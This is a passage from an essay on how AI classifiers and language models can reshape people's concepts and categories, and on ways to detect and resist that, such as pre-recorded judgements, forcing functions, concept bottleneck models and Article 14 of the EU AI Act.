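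Even research about human labelling can rely on model labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines how papers on language technology report the work of human annotators, and its main dataset consists of details that a language model extracted from 1,603 papers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a similar study of human evaluation, reports a model's labels only for questions on which the model was more than 75 per cent accurate when checked against human labels. Both studies disclose their use of a model, but someone who later downloads such a dataset may see only a column called "label" and not know that a model produced it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data come from, describes a convention that would help, in which human labels are called "gold", model labels are called "silver", and the link between them is recorded.

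Having a person check the labels does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations, including some in New York about vaccines during the pandemic. The workers decided which themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, each excerpt contained. Some worked alone, and others saw a language model's suggested labels. A theme counted as present if at least three of five workers chose it.

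Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used these assisted labels as the ground truth, the models' measured performance rose significantly. For example, suppose a model matches unaided workers on 70 labels out of 100, and so scores 70 per cent. If workers who see its suggestions adopt its label in half of the other 30 cases, it will score 85 per cent without having improved.

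This experiment shows that the model's suggestions changed the workers' judgements. The themes were matters of interpretation, so the model's labels may have been as good as the workers' own. Nobody tested how the workers labelled excerpts after the suggestions stopped. But even if they immediately returned to labelling as they had before, a dataset can preserve the changed judgements, because the next system learns from the labels they gave at the time.

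Human ground truth can also rest on few people's judgements. The 37 labelling tasks in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of labelling text with language models, averaged only 2.2 human annotators per item.

### Mixing old and new data

How long a model's category lasts in the data depends on how much independent human material developers keep adding. In Hardt's analysis of language models, each new model learns from a mixture in which a share λ comes from the previous model and the rest from people, so every round multiplies the remaining error by λ. With 10 per cent human data (λ = 0.9), the error falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds, as it did with the videos.

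However, developers rarely throw old data away. If they keep everything and add human and model-made text in fixed proportions, the error after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−r), where r is the human share of what they add. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds if r is one half, and 1,024 times as many if r is one tenth. When r is small, the error still approaches zero, but too slowly to help in practice.

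Both calculations assume that the human data are independent of the model. If the people who supply the "fresh" labels have already adopted the model's category, adding their labels does not correct anything. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point in describing AI as a receiver of information as well as a producer of it.

### When everyone uses the same model

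A category also spreads when many organisations use the same few models, the monoculture that Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn about. Suppose ten platforms each miss 20 per cent of veiled threats. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given threat is about one in ten million. If they all use the same classifier, it is one in five. People who move between platforms will also find the same category on each one, with nothing to suggest that it could be different.

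Different models do not always agree, as the tests of hate speech showed, so using several suppliers offers some protection. That protection may be weaker if the suppliers train their models on similar data or on labels that another company's model produced.

Uniformity can be useful. Patients benefit when every hospital means the same thing by "stage 2", and a good shared category does not displace any concepts or judgements worth keeping.

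### Words and meanings

The clearest sign that language models have affected human language is a change in vocabulary. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) counted words in more than 15 million abstracts of medical papers and compared each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection from its earlier trend. The word "delves" appeared about 28 times as often as projected. The words that suddenly became common in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper about anything, whereas those that did so during the pandemic were mostly nouns for new subject matter, such as the names of drugs. Kobak and colleagues calculate from the size of the excess that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts.

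These authors may not have changed their own vocabulary, since a program may have written "delves" for them. Speech is better evidence of such a change. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use words typical of ChatGPT more often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift". Some may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, but this is less likely in a conversational podcast. People seem to pick up words from ChatGPT, either directly or from one another.

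But people can change how often they use a word without changing what they mean by it. A biologist who "delves into" a protein is doing what she did when she "examined" it. People can also use a word as often as before but apply it to different cases, like the moderator who still marked 20 posts after her concept had changed. To detect that, we would need to know what people apply the word to, or at least which other words they use around it.

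Linguists can measure the second of these by representing each word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of texts, and comparing the lists for different periods. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam did this in 2019 with abstracts from psychology journals going back to 1980. "Addiction" had moved from physical dependence on substances towards dependence on games and the internet, and "trauma" had moved towards psychological injury. These shifts are much closer to conceptual change than a rise in the use of "delve" is, but the texts predate ChatGPT. A repeat of the study on recent abstracts would be harder to interpret because language models helped to write many of them, so a shift in the numbers might reflect how the models use a word rather than how psychologists do.

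Even a real shift can be hard to interpret. Few people could have been addicted to the internet in 1980, so perhaps the world changed rather than the concept of addiction. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes this as a general problem in periods of rapid technological change, when it may be unclear whether a concept has changed, the things it refers to have changed, or people now apply it by different criteria. All three may happen together. When a public figure announces that an AI is conscious, for example, some people conclude that he is unwell, others that he needs to read more philosophy, and others that he has finally understood. The paper offers no data to distinguish these possibilities. A test would have to hold the cases fixed, for instance by showing people the same posts in different years.

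### Erasing non-Western concepts

Some philosophers think that the loss will be greatest in cultures that contributed little to the training data. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, calls this "generative hermeneutical erasure". The argument has four steps:

1. Language models learn mainly from Western, English-language text, so Western concepts dominate their answers.
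2. The answers sound objective, as if they came from no culture in particular.
3. People elsewhere increasingly consult these models, including as tutors.
4. Their own ways of explaining experience gradually fall out of use and are eventually lost.

The main example concerns the Akan people of Ghana, who have several concepts with no direct Western equivalent. *Okra* is what gives life to the body, and *sunsum* is roughly a person's activating principle. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as "What gives life to the body?" and "What drives a person?", and reports that no answer used the Akan concepts. Mollema objects that ChatGPT does not use *okra* to explain anything unless someone brings it up, though it may well be able to define the word if asked.

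Evidence beyond these queries also supports the first step. Mollema cites research by Atari and colleagues, who compared GPT's answers to psychological surveys with those of people in many countries. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in a group of rich, mostly English-speaking countries, including the United States, Canada and Britain. In one test, respondents choose which two of three things belong together. Given bread, lettuce and an oven, people who think in categories pair bread with lettuce because both are food, while people who think in terms of use pair bread with the oven. GPT's answers strongly favoured categories, as those of people in Western countries tend to.

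The models themselves could also plausibly lose rare concepts. Suppose that 5 per cent of the relevant texts explain life in terms of *okra*, and the rest in terms of biology. A model that always gives the most probable answer will never mention *okra*. A model that answers in proportion to the data will mention it 5 per cent of the time on average, but chance can still remove a rare expression. If one text in a thousand uses a word, a sample of a thousand model-written texts has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the word cannot learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output. Hardt's calculation does not account for this loss because it assumes unlimited data.

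There is much less evidence for the later steps. Mollema presents the Akan case as hypothetical and gives no evidence that Akan speakers use these concepts less than they did, or that chatbots would be the reason. Schools, churches and television brought Western explanations to Ghana long before ChatGPT, so even a measured decline would be hard to attribute to chatbots. Someone who learns a biological account of life can also keep the concept of *okra*, using one in a hospital and the other at a funeral.

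Mollema considers the objection that cultures have much in common, since anyone will fetch an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that shared concepts are safe because they are common in the data, and that the concepts at risk are those without a Western counterpart. This is a good answer to an objection about which concepts would disappear, but it does not show that people give up a concept because a chatbot fails to mention it.

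If erasure does happen, some of it will be epistemic hijacking. An adult who used to explain her brother's behaviour by his *sunsum* might unthinkingly adopt a chatbot's vocabulary instead. She would then have lost a concept, though whether the new one serves her worse depends on what she wanted to understand. Her children may never learn the word, in which case they would have no concept for the chatbot to override. To find out whether either is happening, researchers would have to ask Akan speakers of different ages how they use these words, and ask again some years later.

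## Detecting and resisting the displacement of concepts

A platform about to install a classifier knows when the change will begin, which gives it an advantage over anyone studying how the Akan use *okra*. It can check how its moderators sort posts beforehand, check again later, and keep some moderators from using the tool at all.

### How to test for hijacking

Suppose the platform employs 40 moderators, and its new tool will label posts as threats. A test for hijacking could have six steps:

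1. Before the tool arrives, every moderator sorts a batch of test posts alone and gives a reason for each decision.
2. Every batch includes clear cases, borderline cases and kinds of post that are new to both the moderators and the tool.
3. The platform picks 20 moderators at random to use the tool, and the other 20 never see it.
4. After some months, the first group sorts a new batch with the tool's labels on the screen, while the second group sorts it without them.
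5. The platform takes the tool away, and both groups sort further batches alone, once immediately and once several weeks later.
6. People who have never used the tool compare the earlier and later ways of sorting, without knowing which is which, and decide which serves the platform's purpose better.

Without the first step, nobody could rule out that the moderators had always sorted posts this way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar record for accountants, who would write down their conclusion, their main evidence and their confidence before seeing a language model's output. The paper adds that this first position need not be correct. An incorrect one can still be used to detect hijacking, because the record only has to show where the person started.

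Testing a moderator only on clear cases would miss most changes, because she will still get those cases right if her threshold has moved a little. Borderline posts reveal a moved threshold. Unfamiliar posts rule out the possibility that she flags a joke only because she remembers that the tool flagged it. Pairs of posts that differ in one respect are especially useful. If she flags "I'm going to destroy you at chess tonight" and passes "I'm going to win at chess tonight", she is probably sorting by vocabulary, not just using a lower threshold.

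The comparison group rules out other causes, such as new slang, a violent story in the news, or practice with the test. Random assignment matters because moderators who volunteer for the tool may already classify cases as it does. The two groups should also work in separate teams. If they discuss cases with each other, the tool's category may spread to the comparison group, and the comparison will then understate the tool's effect.

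These invented results show how the comparison works.

| Group | Veiled threats flagged, before | Veiled threats flagged, after removal | Violent jokes flagged, before | Violent jokes flagged, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tool | 90% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Never used it | 90% | 85% | 10% | 15% |

The first group moved by 30 percentage points on each kind of post and the second by 5, so the estimated effect of the tool is 25 points. But people differ a good deal in how much they pick up. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 30 points, close to the spread of error rates in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the estimate has a standard error of 30 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 9.5 points, and an effect of 25 points would be easy to distinguish from chance. The platform would need about 140 moderators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an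 effect of 10 points, and few employers have that many.

Comparing steps 4 and 5 separates carry-over from compliance. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes how well people perform with a system from how well they can later perform without it. The delayed session addresses the other explanation Vicente and Matute considered, a lapse of attention, which should fade as people get used to working alone again. Every session should have the same time limit. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

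The last step is to rule out the possibility that the change is an improvement. The judges need a written statement of the platform's purpose, and they should focus on posts that the two methods sort differently. They should also use evidence of outcomes, such as police reports, where it exists.

That leaves the fourth condition, that the moderator gave way to the tool's category without judging it to be better. The reasons she gave in steps 1 and 5 help to test this. If she says she went through the disagreements and found the tool was right, and can describe some of them, she probably revised her concept deliberately. If her reasons have changed and she hasn't noticed, that suggests hijacking.

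Vicente and Matute's experiments include much of this design, with the practice round as a simple baseline. But the participants gave no reasons, and the "purpose" was a rule the researchers had made up.

The full procedure is time-consuming. If 40 moderators each complete four sessions of 100 posts, and take a minute to judge each post and give a reason, the total is about 270 hours.

A baseline is best recorded before moderators start using the tool, because it is hard to reconstruct later. Moderators who have used the tool for a year can't reliably report how they would once have judged a post, since they have to answer with the concept they have now. New recruits haven't used the tool, but they have less experience and learn the job from colleagues who have used it. The best substitute is the archive of decisions made before the tool arrived. Moderators could judge posts they handled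 then a second time, with their earlier decisions hidden. But archives often contain decisions without reasons, and old slang may confuse moderators whether or not the tool has changed their judgement.

A randomly assigned comparison group can partly make up for a missing baseline, because the two groups should have started out alike on average, but it can't show how any particular moderator changed. If the platform gives everyone the tool on the same day without testing anyone first, it has neither a baseline nor a comparison group.

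### Judging before seeing the label

The simplest way to protect a person's judgement is to ask for it before showing them the system's. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are meant to slow people down.

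*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three forcing functions in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers saw photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With a forcing function, workers had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives results for finding the ingredient, the first part of the task.

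| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions made people less likely to follow bad advice, but those people still did much worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI at all. Forcing functions also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, people who saw its suggestion immediately must have been right on about 72 per cent of the questions where it was correct, compared with about 67 per cent for people with a forcing function. These estimates are rough because the published averages are adjusted. Resisting good advice seems to have offset some of the gain from resisting bad advice.

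The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants found these interfaces more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On the task as a whole, only people who said they enjoy thinking hard improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

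*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. An AI gave each abnormality a score, and a red triangle marked any score of 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses.

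The triangle had a separate effect. Radiologists who saw it from the start reported 20 per cent of the abnormalities that scored just below 60 per cent and 48 per cent of those that scored just above. Among those who diagnosed first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. Some increase is natural because the two sets contained different abnormalities, but the increase was 13 percentage points larger for the radiologists who saw the triangle from the start. The effect almost disappeared for abnormalities that threatened the animal's life.

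Diagnosing first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But the radiologists who diagnosed first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing its output, or about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI disagreed. For the abnormalities on which experts usually agree, the group that diagnosed first was right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) and slightly less often when the AI was right (94 against 96 per cent). With so few radiologists, differences this small could be due to chance.

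Later evidence is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports studies finding that judging first reduces reliance on wrong advice, but also that experts who judge first make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

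These trials measured people's decisions while they were using the system, so they did not test whether forcing functions protect concepts. Two experiments suggest that the protection is limited. Glickman and Sharot's participants always judged the faces before they saw the AI's answer, and their first answers still drifted towards "more sad". In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who did half the task alone before getting the AI's help then made its mistake about as often as people who started with its help. Committing to an answer first protects that answer from the AI's influence, but people can still learn from the label they see afterwards.

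Warnings are one of the few countermeasures to carry-over that researchers have tested. In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute found that telling people about the risk of AI error reduced how much of the AI's bias they acquired. However, people in these experiments acquired a threshold rather than a concept.

Recording first judgements shows drift as it happens, even if it doesn't prevent it. If a moderator's first answers agree with the tool a little more each month, while those of colleagues without the tool do not, the platform has an early sign that the moderator's judgement is drifting.

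### Showing the features behind a label

Another approach is to show people why the system chose its label so that they can check it, but explanations do not reliably help. *AI Watchdog* reports five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, on finding the shortest path through a network and on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and full ones reduced it more. In both tasks, people can check a good explanation quickly.

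The form of the advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the caller's race and religion at random. A biased system led participants to send the police more often to Black and Muslim men when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. A flag leaves the person to decide how to respond, although a moderator could still pick up a bad category of "risk" from the flags.

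A concept bottleneck model goes further by making its label depend entirely on features people can understand. One part, g, turns a case x into a list of features, and another, f, turns the features into a label, so the output is f(g(x)). (Researchers call these features "concepts", a narrower use of the word than in the definition of hijacking.) A hypothetical model for detecting threats might add 2 for "violent word" and 3 for "knows where the victim can be found", subtract 2 for "friendly tone", and subtract 1 from every total. If g finds none of these features in the sentence about the daughter's school, the total is −1 and the score is 0.27. A moderator can tick "knows where the victim can be found", which raises the total to 2 and the score to 0.88, and changes the label to "threat".

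Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models on 705 people. One task was to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, using features such as time pressure and a request to open an attachment. The other was to tell apart two species of sparrow, using features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight.

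| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and features | 83% | 82% |
| Label and features that users could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of AI support were not statistically significant in either task. In the email task, seeing the model's features helped people notice its mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw its features were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label. In the sparrow task, people with either version that showed features did significantly better than people working alone, while people with only the label did not.

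Being able to change the features helped less than one might expect. About a third of the people who could change them never did. In the sparrow task, those who changed at least one reached 86 per cent, a barely significant improvement over people who saw only the label. But people who choose to change features may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because leaving out those who changed nothing made no such difference in the email task. That is weak evidence, since care may help more with birds than with emails. People who changed features also rated the system's ability slightly lower, which seems reasonable after seeing it mistake a plain chest for a striped one.

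The model also needs more labelled data than an ordinary classifier. The sparrow model learned to detect features from 28,470 labelled feature values, and the researchers limited it to six features to avoid overwhelming its users.

The main limitation with respect to hijacking is that users can correct what the model detected, but not which features it considers or how much each one counts. If the invented threat model had no box for knowing where the victim lives, a moderator could not express what is wrong with the post by correcting the model. She might even come to think that the boxes on her screen cover everything that makes a post a threat. Neufeld's account of concepts suggests that this is a real danger, because people's beliefs about why something belongs to a category can outlast the examples they learned them from.

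Bogani and colleagues tested how people made judgements while using the model. An earlier study they mention, by Das and colleagues, has a design that would be better suited to detecting hijacking. Participants played a game alone, then with concept-based explanations, and then alone again, and the explanations improved their unaided play. Bogani and colleagues count this design as a drawback because it tests training rather than decision support, but hijacking is a kind of unintended training. However, Das and colleagues had only 15 people in each condition, and a hijacking test would also need a system with a bad category.

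*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which some secondary-school students practised mathematics with help from GPT-4, then took an exam without it. Students who had used an ordinary chat interface scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss. The students lost a skill, or failed to gain one, so the result doesn't show that hints protect concepts, but the same design could test whether they do.

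### Leaving difficult cases open

People don't need to correct a label if the system never forces a case into one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose several ways to leave the meaning of an ambiguous term open. A model could show different readings side by side with short reasons, ask which one the user means, or decline to answer. Developers would have to reward such replies in training, because current methods tend to favour a single confident answer. A moderator could also ask for a stricter or more lenient reading. The model could compare a post with examples that people had already judged, as a court compares a new case with precedents, instead of applying an abstract definition.

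They also describe a system, presented by Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. This requires several runs of the model for every post, plus human time. If 5 per cent of 10,000 posts produced inconsistent verdicts and each took two minutes to review, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours.

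The method finds cases on which the model is unstable, which are not always the ones it gets wrong. A model that always treats violent words as a sign of a threat will classify a joke containing them as a threat however the policy is paraphrased. Llama 3 misclassified almost every post that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and a paraphrased policy might well have produced the same mistake.

An "unclassified" option has a similar weakness if it depends on the classifier's own score. The simple word-counting classifier, for example, gave a score of 0.65 to "I will kill you lol" and 0.18 to the sentence about the daughter's school. If it leaves every score between 0.3 and 0.7 unclassified, the moderator can judge the joke herself, but it will still label the menacing sentence harmless. A better version would let moderators mark posts as unclassified too, and add a note when no label fits. Those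 notes would help the platform find gaps in its categories, and the unclassified posts would be good material for the borderline part of the test.

Disagreement among annotators is another sign that a case is difficult, but a single majority label hides it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts how each annotator would label a comment. The platform chooses the makeup of a jury, for example one in which half the jurors belong to a group that often receives threats, and the system estimates how that jury would vote. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed.

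A moderator who sees that seven of twelve jurors would call a post a threat knows that the classification is open to dispute, which she could not learn from the label "threat" alone. But the votes are a model's predictions, and they may be wrong about how a particular group would see a post. The trial also measured which labels changed, so it doesn't show whether people who see divided votes keep their own concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' suggestions have not been tested.

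### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

When two people mean different things by a word, they can often sort it out by talking. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, want people to be able to do the same with AI. In their example, someone asks for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". She wants bold shapes and less text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If she replies "make it less childish", the system may change the colours without cutting the text, because neither side has said what the disagreement is about.

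The framework represents each side's understanding of a task as a "frame". A frame lists the attributes that matter, their preferred values, how they depend on one another, what is not allowed, what to aim for and how much each consideration counts. It also includes an overall view of the task, such as whether the poster is more like a birthday invitation or a museum display. Comparing two frames part by part shows where they differ. Either side can then make a "move", such as adding an attribute, changing a priority or proposing a different analogy.

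The moderator's dispute with the classifier would look like this:

| Part of the frame | Moderator | Classifier | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Intent, and access to the victim | Violent words | Add access to the victim |
| Values | "Kill" between friends is harmless | "Kill" is always a warning sign | Give contrasting examples |
| Priorities | Protecting people comes first | Matching past reports comes first | State the purpose and reorder |

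This would help with the fourth condition for hijacking, because the moderator would have to look at the tool's category before accepting it. It requires a system that can discuss its criteria, so it suits a chatbot better than a program that only outputs a label. The frame on the screen may still not describe how the model sorts posts. Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the frame as a working description of the system's interpretation, without assuming that it reveals the model's internal state. A model could output that access to the victim matters and still sort posts by their violent words. The moderator would have to test it on new posts to find out.

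Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework through more than 200 hours of discussion and comparison with existing systems. They illustrate it with worked examples but did not test it with users, so nobody yet knows how long such a repair takes or whether it lasts. A chatbot's fluent arguments might also persuade the moderator to give up a better interpretation than the chatbot's, though she would at least have heard reasons for the change.

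### Who gets to define the category

A moderator may repair her own understanding of "threat" without changing the platform's policy. The people a category describes usually have even less influence. In *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025) argue that people should have "hermeneutical autonomy", the ability to govern the terms and concepts they and others use to describe their experience. The paper draws on the experiences of two trans women, an online community administrator and a researcher. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito ask researchers to start from a community's own vocabulary rather than translate everything into academic terms.

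The argument is about research, but it also applies to classifiers. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that social media platforms remove a disproportionate amount of trans health information because of organised false reporting. A classifier trained on those reports would treat a harassment campaign as evidence of what is harmful. Trans users could point this out before the classifier is trained. They could also help write the instructions for annotators, choose test cases and be among the judges in the last step of the detection procedure.

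Participation can't mean that everyone's description of their own experience prevails. The man who wrote about the daughter's school may insist he was joking, while the girl's mother will say he threatened her. Both are describing their own experience, so the platform has to decide whose account matters more for its purpose. If the purpose is to protect people, the mother has the better claim. Members of a community also disagree with each other, so a platform that consults only one spokesperson may replace its own narrow category with another narrow one.

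People who had no part in defining a category can sometimes challenge decisions based on it. Under the European Union's data-protection law, someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can generally ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain when an online platform removes their post or refuses to remove one they reported. The platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone.

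These rights apply to individual decisions, but a defective category produces many of them. If a reviewer restores one joke, the classifier will still flag the next one. After years of using the classifier's category, the reviewer may also come to share it and reject a valid complaint. Complaints are more useful for correcting a category when the platform groups them by kind and gives them to the people who set the policy. They also provide independent cases that can keep a moderator's threshold from drifting indefinitely.

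### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

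These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, which include hiring, marking exams and assessing people's credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. Content moderation is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not cover the moderator's tool.

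The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and designing against mental shortcuts such as fixing on the first answer offered. Article 14 fits the first of these measures well, but it does not require any particular method, such as judging before seeing the output. Awareness alone may not be enough. Warnings reduced the bias that Vicente and Matute's participants acquired, but Levari and colleagues' participants kept widening their categories even after a warning.

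Hijacking also creates a problem that Article 14 does not address. A recruiter who has adopted the system's idea of a "qualified" applicant will see nothing in its ranking to override, even if she knows that people rely too much on machines. Having two people check the ranking has the same weakness if both have used the system for years. An employer that wanted to follow the spirit of the article could give one of the two checks to someone who rarely uses the system.

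### When the human category is worse

All these countermeasures could protect prejudice as easily as sound judgement. Pierson and colleagues' program found sources of pain in Black patients' knees that the doctors' standard scale missed, and a hospital that shielded its doctors from such a program would have preserved the scale's flaw. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists when measured against the majority opinion of other experts, but radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's made very little use of it. Getting someone to commit to a bad category in writing may make matters worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether its protocol would reduce harmful reliance or strengthen a mistaken first opinion.

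This is a good argument against treating resistance as a goal. A low rate of agreement with an AI is no more an achievement than a high one. It is still worth recording how people sorted cases before the AI arrived, because without that record nobody can tell whether the change was an improvement. The last step of the procedure is deliberately neutral, since the judges don't know which sorting came first and may prefer the new one.

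The judges may share the old prejudice. Doctors who had learned the standard scale, for example, would have been poor judges of a program that contradicted it. So a platform should also look for outside evidence, such as what happened to people after they reported a post.

People can also let good changes through without simply trusting the system. The moderator and the invented classifier disagreed on 20 of 100 posts. At two minutes each, she and a few colleagues could review them in 40 minutes, considering the platform's purpose and whatever they can find out about the people involved. If they conclude that the classifier is right about some kind of post, they can adopt its category for those posts and keep their own for the rest. The review also makes Lange's advice to defer by default easier to follow, because it gives them evidence about when deferring is sound.

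Such a review works only while somebody still disagrees with the system. So it makes sense to keep a few moderators working without the tool, even if it is better than they are on average. Their category may be worse than the tool's, but the platform can compare their decisions with everyone else's to see which posts to review. If the tool caught veiled threats that moderators had overlooked for years, those posts would be among the differences, and the women who had received them could say which sorting was better.
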